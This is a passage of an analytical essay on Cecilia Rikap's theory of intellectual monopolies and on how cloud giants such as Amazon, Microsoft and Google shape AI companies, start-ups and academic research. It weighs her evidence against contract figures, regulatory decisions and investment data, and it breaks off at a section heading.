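# Cecilia Rikap on Intellectual Monopolies and Big Tech's Control of AI

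## Who Rikap is and what she means by an intellectual monopoly

Cecilia Rikap is an economist who studies how large companies turn knowledge that many people produced into assets that only those companies can use. She calls such companies intellectual monopolies. Her recent work focuses on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest Western sellers of cloud computing (processing power, storage and software that customers rent over the internet). In her view, these firms steer much of the world's work on artificial intelligence (AI), including work at companies and universities they do not own.

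Rikap is an associate professor and head of research at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP). She earned her doctorate at the University of Buenos Aires, held a post at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and taught international political economy at City, University of London. Her book *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) won the Joan Robinson Prize of the European Association for Evolutionary Political Economy. She wrote *The Digital Innovation Race* with Bengt-Åke Lundvall, an economist of innovation. Her newest book, *The Rulers*, came out in August 2026. According to Verso's page for the book, it draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data on venture capital, acquisitions, open-source software, AI conferences and patents.

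### How knowledge becomes an exclusive asset

An intangible asset is something valuable without physical form that a firm can keep others from using, such as code, data, a patent, a brand or know-how. Two engineers can use the same equation at once without either losing anything, so knowledge like this can earn money for a single owner only once a legal or practical barrier keeps others from using it freely. Intellectual rent is the profit above the normal rate that a firm earns because others must pay for knowledge or data behind such a barrier.

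Economists used to expect this rent to be temporary. A firm would innovate and earn extra until rivals copied the technique, the patent ran out or someone invented something better. Rikap writes about firms that keep earning the rent. In a 2021 summary of her book for the blog Developing Economics, she describes them as relying on "a permanent and expanding monopoly over portions of society's knowledge".

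The process runs in a loop. University laboratories, start-ups, suppliers and volunteer programmers each produce a piece of knowledge. One large company sets the general direction of the work and combines the results, which the contributors mostly cannot do because each holds only a piece. The company keeps the combination to itself through patents and copyright where the law offers them, and otherwise through secrecy. Whoever needs the result then pays for it or accepts the company's terms. Part of the rent funds the next round of research, and a firm that has innovated before is quicker to understand and use new findings. Economists call this absorptive capacity, and Rikap (2022), in *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems*, uses it to explain why the winner of one round tends to win the next. She calls the company's taking of others' knowledge "predation",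 a word she borrows from Thorstein Veblen, the American economist and author of *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). The contributors may well get paid, but she objects that the payment is small compared with the rent.

The 2021 book's chapter on Amazon illustrates the loop. Rikap mapped the organisations whose researchers most often co-wrote papers with Amazon's in 2018 and 2019, and compared the map with Amazon's patents. The company worked with thousands of organisations but shared ownership of its patents with hardly any of them. It also drew on open-source code and the work of outside programmers, and counted more than 700,000 developers in its ecosystem. Amazon kept exclusive control of what it made from these contributions. Its most advanced machine-learning algorithms are secret, as are the data it collects from individuals and organisations. It rents out some of the algorithms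 through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, as a "black box", so customers send in data and get an answer back without seeing the code.

A joint paper without a joint patent need not mean that Amazon took anything from the co-author, because papers and patents do not record the same research. There may have been nothing to patent, or the university may have preferred to publish. Rikap also writes that algorithms of this kind improve by themselves as they process more data, but a model in service does not usually change with use. To improve it, the company has to keep the records and train the model again, so its advantage depends on which data the law and its contracts allow it to keep.

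Firms have always guarded know-how, but Rikap traces the rise of intellectual monopolies to changes in law and policy from about 1980 onwards. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act allowed publicly funded research to be patented and licensed exclusively to private firms. Other measures extended intellectual property to software and living beings, and the TRIPS agreement of the 1990s spread the stricter rules to most of the world. Meanwhile, American antitrust policy narrowed its focus to consumer welfare, a test that companies offering free services pass easily. As a sign of the result, she cites Dernis and colleagues (2019), who found that the 2,000 companies with the largest research budgets held 60% of the patents filed across the world's five largest patent offices. This high share shows that big firms own most patents, but it is spread across too many companies to show that a handful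 own most knowledge.

### Where the idea came from, and what it is not

The Italian economist Ugo Pagano coined the term "intellectual monopoly capitalism" in a 2014 article in the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, although some accounts credit Rikap with it. Rikap herself credits Pagano in her 2022 article, as she and the French economist Cédric Durand did in *Intellectual monopoly capitalism*, a 2021 essay in Social Europe.

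Pagano's evidence concerned intellectual property rights, mainly who holds them and how concentrated they have become. Durand and William Milberg then applied the idea to global value chains, in which a lead company spreads production across suppliers in many countries. A supplier may know how to make its own component, but only the lead company knows how all the components fit together and who else could make each one. This knowledge can be worth a great deal even without a patent.

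Rikap's recurring example is Apple. Foxconn, Apple's main assembler, owns its factories but decides little about what happens in them. Weeks before one iPhone launch, Apple changed the screen, and Foxconn managers woke workers in the middle of the night to meet the new requirements. Apple later moved part of Foxconn's business to another Chinese manufacturer, Luxshare Precision. *Capitalism as Usual?* (Rikap, 2023) reports that Apple invested specially in bringing Luxshare into its supply chain, and that within a few months Luxshare was delivering last-minute orders.

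Rikap's own addition, developed partly with Lundvall and alongside Durand, concerns research and data. In her account, the leading company organises the production of new knowledge as well as goods, through a network of universities, start-ups and other firms that she and Lundvall call a corporate innovation system. If the company also holds large stores of data and the algorithms to process them, it controls a means of inventing more things. She concludes that legal ownership is a poor guide to a company's size. A firm that can dictate another's prices, quality standards and exclusivity clauses has what she calls control beyond ownership, the power to direct what another organisation does and profit from it without owning that organisation.

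Unlike a patent, which gives its holder the sole right to one invention for a limited time, an intellectual monopoly may rest on secrets, data and experience that never expire. Rikap argues that the strongest firms can bear the consequences of infringing others' patents, citing Apple's violation of patents held by the chip designer Qualcomm as an example.

An intellectual monopoly does not need a large market share. Amazon competes with millions of other sellers on its own marketplace, but it owns the data from that marketplace. Saudi Aramco also has enormous market power, but in Rikap's scheme that power comes from control of a natural resource. A platform is only one of the arrangements through which an intellectual monopoly can work. Others include value chains, franchises and networks of local suppliers. Large drug companies use no platform, and they outsource most steps of their research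 while still collecting the rent.

### Chokepoints, panopticons and the three "rulers"

In *The Rulers* Rikap asks which of these companies has the widest control. Her answer depends on two further terms, "chokepoint" and "panopticon", which she explained to Alessio Giussani in the Green European Journal interview *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026). A chokepoint is control of one input or market that others cannot avoid. A panopticon was originally a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Rikap uses the word for a position from which a firm sees the information passing through a whole network and can plan accordingly.

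In *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, written for the LSE Review of Books, Tim Christiaens contrasts Rikap's firms with older "Fordist" corporations, which grew by buying up their supply chains and running research in their own laboratories. Today's leading firms coordinate organisations that remain independent on paper. Christiaens compares the result to the Marvel films, which look separate but all belong to Disney. In the same way, he suggests, Google, YouTube, a university department of AI ethics and a town government may all be parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The comparison obscures a difference in ownership. Disney owns Marvel and Alphabet owns YouTube, but nobody owns the town government in that way, so showing that Alphabet controls it would require evidence of how much the town could refuse.

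Rikap told the Green European Journal that IBM and Coca-Cola have been intellectual monopolies for decades, IBM by capturing science and Coca-Cola by building a brand and the stories around it. But Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), a review of *The Rulers*, points out that IBM sought to bring the creation of knowledge in-house. If an intellectual monopoly depends on knowledge made with others, IBM in its prime is at best a partial fit, and so is Coca-Cola. In the interview, Rikap uses the term more loosely than in her definition, applying it to any firm that uses intangibles to extend its control of the economy.

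Even in the looser usage, a firm is an intellectual monopoly only if it can use its knowledge against others, and some firms rich in knowledge cannot. Rikap argues that a start-up with a brilliant algorithm and little else usually cannot turn it into economic power by itself, because it lacks the other pieces needed to make a product. Such a start-up often ends up as a contractor to a company that has those pieces.

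Unilever is an odder example of a panopticon. Rikap chooses it because its name is on packets throughout the supermarket, and she argues that a firm selling across so many markets has broad oversight of them. But selling many brands is different from watching a network. Unilever knows its own sales and whatever the shops choose to pass on, while the supermarket can track sales of every brand it stocks, including those of Unilever's rivals. By Rikap's own definition, the retailer would be a better example.

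The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, which designs the ones most used for AI, are each an intellectual monopoly with a chokepoint. Neither is a ruler, because the power of each is limited to semiconductors, even though Nvidia has the highest market value of any company in the world. Rikap says that only Amazon, Microsoft and Google "combine multiple chokepoints and the largest panopticon of Western capitalism". Nvidia's chips end up in their data centres, and other companies' software is sold in their clouds, which Rikap likens to supermarkets for digital technology. The three also reach more start-ups than anyone else through investment and cloud services, and Google and Microsoft have the greatest hold over academic AI research.

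The word "Western" excludes Alibaba, which she placed beside the three in 2023, at the head of a separate Chinese hierarchy. In 2021 she grouped five American companies together: Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. She has since dropped Apple and Facebook, which do not run a cloud business of this kind.

Apple is the harder of the two to exclude. It controls app developers' access to iPhone owners. In 2021 it made other companies' apps ask permission before collecting users' data while, by Rikap's account, it continued to collect data itself. It also knows its supply chain in great detail. Apple therefore controls more than one chokepoint and can observe a very large network. The best defence of where Rikap draws the line is that cloud providers reach a broader range of organisations. Apple's network consists of people who make, sell or use things for Apple devices, whereas a bank,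 a hospital and a car maker may all rent from the same cloud. But this is a difference of degree, and the word "largest" ranks companies without setting a threshold for how large a panopticon has to be before its owner rules anything.

Nvidia may soon test the line between holding a chokepoint and being a ruler. It is using its profits to offer its chips as a service in data centres that the three cloud giants do not own. Rikap takes this as confirmation, since the company with the best chokepoint in the industry evidently thinks it needs a cloud as well. The move supports her view that the cloud matters. It fits less well with the idea of three secure rulers, because profits from a single chokepoint can fund an attempt to build a rival cloud, and because the three also depend on Nvidia as long as they must buy its chips. Still, renting out chips is only part of what she means by a cloud.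 Nvidia would become a ruler on her terms if thousands of other firms came to buy and sell their software through it, and its service in independent data centres does not yet give it that role.

*The Rulers* goes further than this classification requires. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) quotes Rikap's claim that the three are "capable of controlling nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI", and rightly calls it bold. A company that rents its software from Microsoft depends on Microsoft, but Microsoft controls the company only if it can get it to do something it would otherwise not have done. Most reviews have still been warm. Penguin Random House's page for *The Rulers* quotes Ben Tarnoff in the *New York Review of Books*, who calls it the most comprehensive picture yet of how these firms acquire and use power, and Alex Shephard in the *New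 Republic*, who finds the argument that they have become state-like "particularly compelling". The publisher chose these quotations, though, and Critical Takes, which also admired the book, had published an article by Rikap the year before.

### A new kind of capitalism, or the old one?

Rikap's concept is part of a wider debate on the left about how the technology giants have changed capitalism. In the usual Marxist account, a feudal lord took part of the peasants' harvest by force or legal privilege and had little reason to improve how they farmed. A capitalist makes money by hiring workers and selling in competition with others, and so has to innovate to survive. Durand's *Technoféodalisme*, published in France in 2020 and described by American Affairs as the first book-length treatment of the subject, argued that digital firms increasingly resemble the lord. With political help, they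 collect rents from users and businesses that cannot leave, instead of earning profits by producing more cheaply.

In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), Evgeny Morozov thought the comparison with feudalism was a sign of intellectual weakness. In his view, capitalism has never relied on market competition alone. It also developed through colonial dispossession, cheap resources seized from poorer countries, and a good deal of violence, so a company that profits from privilege today is still capitalist. Morozov also doubted that technology firms are lazy landlords, since Alphabet and Amazon spend tens of billions on research.

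Durand, in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*, conceded that these were "telling points" and that the likeness to medieval Europe is "distant and incomplete", but held to the hypothesis. If it is wrong, the older critique of capitalism still stands, and if it is right, critics will need new concepts. The political theorist Jodi Dean, whom Morozov also criticized, defended the comparison too, in *Same as It Ever Was* in New Left Review. Durand has since written *Beyond Techno-Feudalism*, which Jeremy Williams's *Book review* (2026) describes as a short book that grew out of a lecture series. Its subtitle refers to a path to "cyber-ecosocialism".

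In *Capitalism as Usual?*, Rikap, who had written with Durand, took a position between his and Morozov's. She argues that feudalism is the wrong name because firms still exploit workers. But she answers the question in her title with "Certainly not", because leading firms now plan production and research far beyond what they own. She calls such a firm a "proactive rentier". A landlord can collect rent passively, but Microsoft has to keep investing in new knowledge and data centres or lose its lead. It ranked fourth in the world for business spending on research when she wrote. Morozov had cited research budgets as evidence against rent, but in her account firms spend this money to keep collecting it.

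This reply is clever, but if low research spending would show a rentier and high spending shows a proactive one, then spending cannot settle whether the profits are rent. The reply will not persuade someone who thinks the giants simply do their work better. Rikap quotes the purest form of that view from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses "monopoly" to mean a company so much better than its rivals that customers can find nothing comparable elsewhere. She answers by asking what makes Google so good, and points to its exclusive data and secret algorithms, without which competitors cannot catch up by working harder.

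Scale is another, simpler explanation. Software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to supply to one more customer, so the biggest seller would earn high margins even if it had taken nothing from anyone. James Bessen's *The New Goliaths*, which SCL's *Book Review* (2023) recommends to lawyers and policymakers, traces corporate dominance in technology and many other industries to complex proprietary software. Like Rikap, Bessen stresses the importance of exclusive knowledge, but his argument does not depend on her claim that the knowledge was captured from others.

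Rikap accepts that scale matters. She says that the marginal cost of cloud software is close to zero and that digital services tend towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. But she argues that the advantage lasts because the firm excludes others, and that society supplied much of what it excludes them from. The first claim is about causes and could be tested, for instance by looking at what happens to a firm's margins once rivals get the same data or code. Whether society deserves a larger share is a separate question that profit figures can't be used to settle.

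The figures Rikap has presented so far fit several explanations. Calligaris and colleagues (2018), whom she cites, studied 26 countries between 2001 and 2014. They found that mark-ups, the gap between price and cost, had grown among the firms where they were already highest, and were higher in industries that rely heavily on digital technology. Rent would produce that pattern, but so would large fixed costs or better products. *Capitalism as Usual?* does not estimate how much of Microsoft's profit is rent. Scholars have begun to examine such claims more closely. *"Technofeudalism" and "Intellectual Monopoly Capitalism"* (2025), in the *Review of Radical Political Economics*, compares the two concepts.

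Rikap's prediction about growth is easier to check against events. Innovations normally make an economy richer as other firms adopt them, adapt them and learn from them. Rikap expects intellectual monopolies to prevent this, leading to stagnation, inequality and a turn towards finance. Part of her case in 2023 was that money was sitting idle when it could have gone into productive investment. Microsoft's cash and short-term investments came to 95% of its annual revenue in 2020 and 78% in 2021. The AI boom has made this part of her argument out of date. By October 2026 Critical Takes, in a sympathetic review of her book, was accusing the technology companies of inflating "a vast and wasteful investment bubble", which is nearly the opposite of leaving money idle. Her point about other firms learning from innovations does not depend on idle cash, since a company can spend heavily on data centres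 and still let nobody else see how its software works.

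## How cloud giants can control AI companies they do not own

Franchising is the most familiar way to control a company without owning it. The owner of a franchised hotel pays for the building and bears the loss if the rooms stay empty. The chain owns the brand, designs and working methods, sets the price the hotel pays for them, and takes a share of the hotel's gross revenue. Apple takes no such share from a supplier like Foxconn, but it has similar control because it can move its orders elsewhere. The hotel owner and the supplier are legally independent, but both depend on something that only the stronger company controls.

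Rikap extends the idea to AI in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, her 2024 report for the British think tank Common Wealth. She notes that control can be separate from ownership even within a single company. At the end of 2023, Alphabet's founders held 51.5% of the votes through a class of shares that made up about 7% of its stock.

Rikap argues that cloud providers can control separate AI companies because those companies depend on them for computing power. A company building the most advanced AI models needs more computing power than it could afford to build for itself, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of what is available. Once a company has built its products on one of their clouds, leaving is difficult, so the provider can influence what the company works on and collect part of what it earns. For this reason, Rikap calls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,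 a "satellite" of Microsoft.

### Computing power and the difficulty of leaving

AI companies' need for computing power is the hardest part of this argument to dispute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the company's compute costs had risen to 58% of revenue by the third quarter.

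But most companies that use AI don't build frontier models. Kaltheuner and Saari observe in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (2026) that customers are turning to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because they are cheaper and often good enough. A company that adapts such a model avoids most of the cost of training but still needs somewhere to run it. Kaltheuner and Saari warn that dependence could therefore move "from models to compute".

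Rikap put the three giants' share of the world cloud market at 65% in 2023. Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 gave Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, a total of 62%. The total has barely moved, although Google has gained on Amazon. Rikap also wrote that Google was still running its cloud at a loss to win customers, but Google's cloud had been making a profit since early 2023. The market shares cover all cloud spending, including storage for bank records and hosting for shop websites, so they are a rough guide to who supplies frontier AI.

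Anthropic's contracts are a more direct measure, at least for one company. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in future purchases of cloud computing. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion of this to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than half, but the rest is large enough to support their competitors.

Leaving a cloud provider is hard because software built on its ready-made services needs rewriting to run elsewhere. Rikap writes that "there is no way out" for start-ups, though she accepts that large customers can improve their bargaining position by paying more to spread their work over several clouds.

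One of Rikap's own examples suggests that depending on a cloud provider does not necessarily mean being controlled by it. She told the Green European Journal that even Netflix does not write all the code behind its service, and rents much of it through the cloud. Netflix's main cloud provider is Amazon, whose Prime Video competes with it. Moving to another provider would be expensive, yet Netflix has remained one of Amazon's strongest streaming rivals for more than a decade.

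### What the investment figures show

As evidence that the giants steer start-ups, Rikap first looked at who funds them. She used Crunchbase, a database of investments in young companies, to find AI companies funded between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and February 2024, and examined the top five investors in each. Google ranked third by number of companies funded, behind Techstars and Y Combinator, two programmes that back very young firms. Microsoft ranked tenth.

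She then took the 150 investors that most often appeared alongside others, linked those that had funded the same companies, and used an algorithm to sort them into clusters. At least one technology giant appeared in every cluster except those for healthcare. She concluded that these giants control most of the AI start-up world.

The map cannot support that conclusion. A link between two investors means that they put money into some of the same companies. It does not show how much either invested, whether either got a board seat, or whether any start-up changed its plans. Rikap kept only the best-connected investors, so large corporate ones were likely to appear throughout. She also counts Samsung, SAP and Tencent as technology giants, so the giant in a given cluster may not be one of the three cloud companies. And if funding many companies meant controlling them, Techstars and Y Combinator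 would rank above Google. A better test would look for start-ups that changed their research after Google or Microsoft invested, and compare them with similar firms that took money from ordinary funds.

Rikap gives one example of steering. She says Microsoft pushed OpenAI to halt work on more advanced models and build an application of an existing one, which became ChatGPT. Microsoft may well have wanted a product sooner, but OpenAI did not stop its advanced work. It had finished training GPT-4, its more advanced model, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, and it released GPT-4 the following March.

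Rikap writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google "invested two-thirds of the $27 billion raised" by AI start-ups in 2023. She gives no source, but the numbers match those the Financial Times published that December from PitchBook, another investment database. Two-thirds of $27 billion is $18 billion. Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI accounts for $10 billion of that, while Amazon had promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google had promised it up to $2 billion. Deals with two companies make up nearly nine-tenths of the $18 billion. Some of that money had been promised but not yet paid, as Amazon's first payment was only $1.25 billion. The figure is good evidence that cloud companies financed two leading AI developers, but we can learn very little from it about the hundreds of other start-ups on Rikap's map.

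### Renting, selling and spending credits

Cloud customers can rent several layers of service. Infrastructure provides storage and processing power, a platform adds tools for building and running programs, and software is a finished program used over the internet. Cloud providers can also offer data as a service. By November 2023, Amazon's Data Exchange offered more than 3,500 datasets from over 300 suppliers.

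Rikap argues that the layers reinforce one another. A customer that stores data in a cloud needs processing power to analyse it, and one that rents software has to run it in that cloud too. Software and data are often cheap or free, while processing large amounts of data is expensive. The cloud giant owns the infrastructure and keeps all the revenue from it, even when an outside firm wrote the software that brought the customer in.

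Except for open-source software, these services are black boxes, so a hospital that rents an image-recognition model cannot study how it works and build a better one. Meanwhile, the provider learns from its customers. Rikap's best example is Microsoft, which improved its systems for training AI while meeting OpenAI's needs, then sold a standard version to others. AI companies also keep secrets from their customers. Anthropic does not publish Claude's code or parameters, so by Rikap's reasoning it too collects intellectual rent, while paying for its computing.

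Software companies also sell through the cloud giants' marketplaces. By January 2023 Amazon's marketplace had 6,783 registered partners, and 2,374 companies offered only one service there. At the other extreme, the security firm Barracuda Networks offered 49 products. Rikap infers that most of these sellers' turnover depends completely on Big Tech, but a company with one product on Amazon's marketplace may also sell it directly or through Microsoft.

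Her account of the rules is stronger evidence. Amazon caps annual price increases, reviews every price change over one to three months, and supplies standard contracts. A seller that needs Amazon's permission to raise its own prices is in much the same position as the hotel owner.

However, the fee she gives, 30% of each transaction, is too high. Under Amazon's January 2024 schedule, the fee was 3% for publicly listed software sold as a service, lower for large private contracts, and higher for software installed on rented servers. At 3%, Amazon probably gains far less from the commission than from the computing power that customers rent to run the software.

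Cloud credits bring in new customers. A start-up that receives Amazon credits can spend them only on Amazon's services. It builds its product with Amazon's tools, and when the credits run out it must either pay or rewrite the product. If it then sells through the marketplace, it also pays a fee. Rikap adds that credits help the giants spot successful projects to buy or copy, but she names no project that a giant copied this way. She also says credits cost the giants very little, because small projects use a tiny part of their capacity. This holds for storage and ordinary software but is less convincing for AI chips that paying customers are competing to rent.

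Academics receive credits too. In 2018, the last year with public figures, Amazon made 387 such research grants to 216 organisations, including 49 to the University of California and 32 to Harvard. Rikap calls the grants highly concentrated. These two universities did receive about a fifth of them, but only nine organisations received five or more. Amazon also ran joint calls for research proposals with the national research councils of Argentina and Brazil. The data show how widely Amazon distributed credits, but not whether the researchers changed their questions or stayed with Amazon afterwards.

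### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI was Rikap's main example in 2024. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, partly as cloud credits, and OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft added $2 billion before ChatGPT's release and committed another $10 billion afterward. In return, it got OpenAI's technology early enough to build it into its own products ahead of rivals. Rikap thinks this worked out better for Microsoft than buying OpenAI would have, because companies wary of Microsoft, such as Salesforce, could buy from OpenAI instead, and regulators paid less attention.

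On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not prevent the firing. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, most of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman was back by 22 November. Rikap treats the episode as proof that OpenAI was a satellite of Microsoft. But if Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, it would not have had to fight the decision after learning of it. Microsoft had enough leverage to pressure the board into reversing its decision, and much of that leverage came from employees who were prepared to leave.

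Her statement that Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI also needs correcting. Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI and was entitled only to a share of its profits. It became a shareholder, with about 27%, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

The cloud contracts have also become less restrictive. Rikap wrote that OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT as a service on other clouds. In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, which it gave up in the October agreement. Within days, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. But OpenAI had also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

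### Anthropic and three clouds at once

Anthropic has never relied on a single cloud giant as much as OpenAI did. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) nevertheless links the company to the argument of *The Rulers*, because all three giants supply its computing power and market its products while competing with it. With the documents for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering, researchers can check this in much more detail than Rikap could in 2024.

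Voting rights give Amazon and Google little control over Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the stakes they were expected to hold after the offering, in shares that generally carry no vote. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. Rikap argues that cloud giants can exert control without votes.

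The purchase contracts support Rikap's argument better. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even for capacity it never uses. Rikap wrote in 2024 that cloud giants can get their investments back when start-ups spend the money on computing. Anthropic's commitments now exceed the sums invested. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Anthropic owes Amazon about six times that amount. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports the same ratio for a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Azure.

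Most of this money will have to come from Anthropic's customers, many of whom can cut their use or leave with little notice. If they do, Anthropic still has to pay. The giants also face a risk, because some of the revenue they expect over the next decade depends on one fast-growing company continuing to pay its bills.

Anthropic also sells through the giants' cloud marketplaces, which brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025, about 16% of that marketplace revenue, some $351 million, went to Amazon or Google, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language article based on Reuters reporting. This is the clearest case of cloud providers taking part of an AI company's income. It may not be rent, though, because the providers also find customers, bill them and collect the money, and any distributor would charge for that.

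The same article reports a warning in the filing that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and that this may affect how they allocate computing power and promote its products. Rikap calls this kind of view a panopticon. However, a prospectus has to list what might go wrong, so the warning does not establish that a cloud company has used the information against Anthropic.

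Cloud giants may also steer AI companies by attaching conditions to funding. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and AllMind lists up to $20 billion from Amazon that depends on milestones. A revenue target pushes a company to sell more, and sooner. But it leaves Anthropic to decide which models to build, so it is a much weaker means of control than Amazon's review of its marketplace sellers' prices.

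Anthropic has also found suppliers elsewhere. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus records a computing contract worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel. Anthropic's other suppliers include the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money strengthens its bargaining position, but would cover only about a sixth of the $475 billion in computing commitments.

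### Influence, dependence and control

A company depends on a supplier if losing that supplier would seriously harm it. The supplier has influence if it can affect the company's decisions, and control if it can generally get the decision it wants even when the company would prefer another. Rikap's evidence is strongest on dependence, but she often treats it as if it proved control.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the contracts gave the cloud companies rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, as well as shares in revenue, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that the deals could raise the cost of switching providers and give the cloud companies sensitive information that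 others lacked. These findings agree with much of Rikap's description, but the report covered what the contracts allowed and their possible effects, and did not find that anyone had broken the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether the partnerships counted as mergers. Under British law, "material influence" over another company's policy is a level below control of that policy. In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of its policy. In November 2024 it had found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. It dropped the Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal tests, so it never decided how much influence Amazon had.

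These decisions came before the much larger contracts of 2025 and 2026. Merger law also deals with one company's power over another, while Rikap is concerned with what three companies can do to a whole industry. In the case she used most, though, the authority examined her question fairly directly and found influence rather than control.

The word "satellite" suited OpenAI best before 2025, when its only cloud supplier was also its largest backer. It fits Anthropic poorly, because Anthropic's revenue reached $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and its main suppliers compete with one another. If Google held back computing power, Amazon and Microsoft would have a strong reason to sell Anthropic more. That protection has limits, because all three want AI companies to keep renting from large clouds, and SpaceX, the most prominent alternative, develops rival models. It is also unclear who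 will end up with most of the profit. Kaltheuner and Saari regard the market as heavily concentrated, but they think it is not yet settled whether applications, models or infrastructure will capture the value in the long run.

Rikap's argument fits smaller companies better than it fits Anthropic. Anthropic's alternatives are not available to a small software company that built its only product on Amazon's tools, sells it through Amazon's marketplace and needs Amazon's approval to raise the price.

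## How Big Tech shapes AI research, talent and open source

Rikap argues that the largest technology companies steer much of academic AI research, along with the work of volunteer programmers, and keep most of the profit from both. In her account, they steer academic research even though a university laboratory has more freedom than a small company that sells software through Amazon's marketplace. The laboratory has public funding and permanent staff, and Amazon does not approve its prices.

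Rikap calls the network around each company a "corporate innovation system", by analogy with a "national innovation system". The British economist Christopher Freeman used the national term in the 1980s to explain how Japan was catching up with the West. He meant a country's companies, universities and government agencies, whose success depends on how well they learn from one another. A corporate system crosses borders and has a single company in charge. Tsinghua University, for example, is part of China's national system but is also one of the ten organisations that most often write papers with Microsoft.

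Rikap and Lundvall (2020), in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, describe how such a system grows. A company organises one project with outside partners, returns to the same partners for related work, and ends up with a network for each technology it develops. These networks and its own laboratories make up the system. The partners carry much of the risk that the research fails. Lundvall and Rikap (2022), in *China's catching-up in Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the other members keep "degrees of autonomy", so the company's control over them is incomplete.

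### Joint papers and private patents

Rikap and Lundvall argue that the cloud giants take knowledge from their partners, which they call predation. To show this, they compared how often each company published with outsiders and how often it shared a patent.

| Company | Papers to 2019 | Papers with outside co-authors | Patents and applications to 2017 | Share co-owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 824 | 719 (87.3%) | 10,063 | 0.1% |
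| Microsoft | 17,405 | 13,622 (78.3%) | 76,109 | 0.2% |
| Google | 6,447 | 5,305 (82.3%) | 25,538 | 0.3% |

Amazon shared 13 patents with other companies and none with universities. Microsoft shared 150 with companies and 11 with universities, and Google shared three with one university, Stanford. Rikap has since given figures that support her argument more strongly than these findings do. In her Common Wealth report, she puts the number of co-owned patents at only a dozen for Big Tech as a whole. In 2026 she said that the three companies co-produce about 90% of their research, a higher share than the table shows for any of them.

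The 2020 paper also divides the first percentage by the second to get an index, which should equal 1 when the two are equal. The printed values, from 27,429 to 87,257, are a hundred times too high. The correct values run from about 270 to 870, so the first percentage is still hundreds of times the second.

US law explains part of the gap. Each owner of a joint patent can generally use it without paying the other, so companies and universities often avoid joint ownership and divide the rights by contract. Showing that Big Tech is unusual would require a benchmark, such as how many patents drug companies share with the universities they publish with. The giants also write papers with one another. Amazon's second and fourth most frequent co-authors are Microsoft and Google, which it can hardly be said to prey on.

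Rikap and Lundvall cite a 2019 *Nature* article in which the journalist Gabriel Popkin interviewed academics funded by Big Tech. The companies avoided discussing new products with them, gave them no internal data and did not usually share profits from products based on their research. One Amazon call for proposals drew more than 800 applications, and the company funded 49, so it learned what some 750 other research teams wanted to work on without paying them.

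### Four strategies

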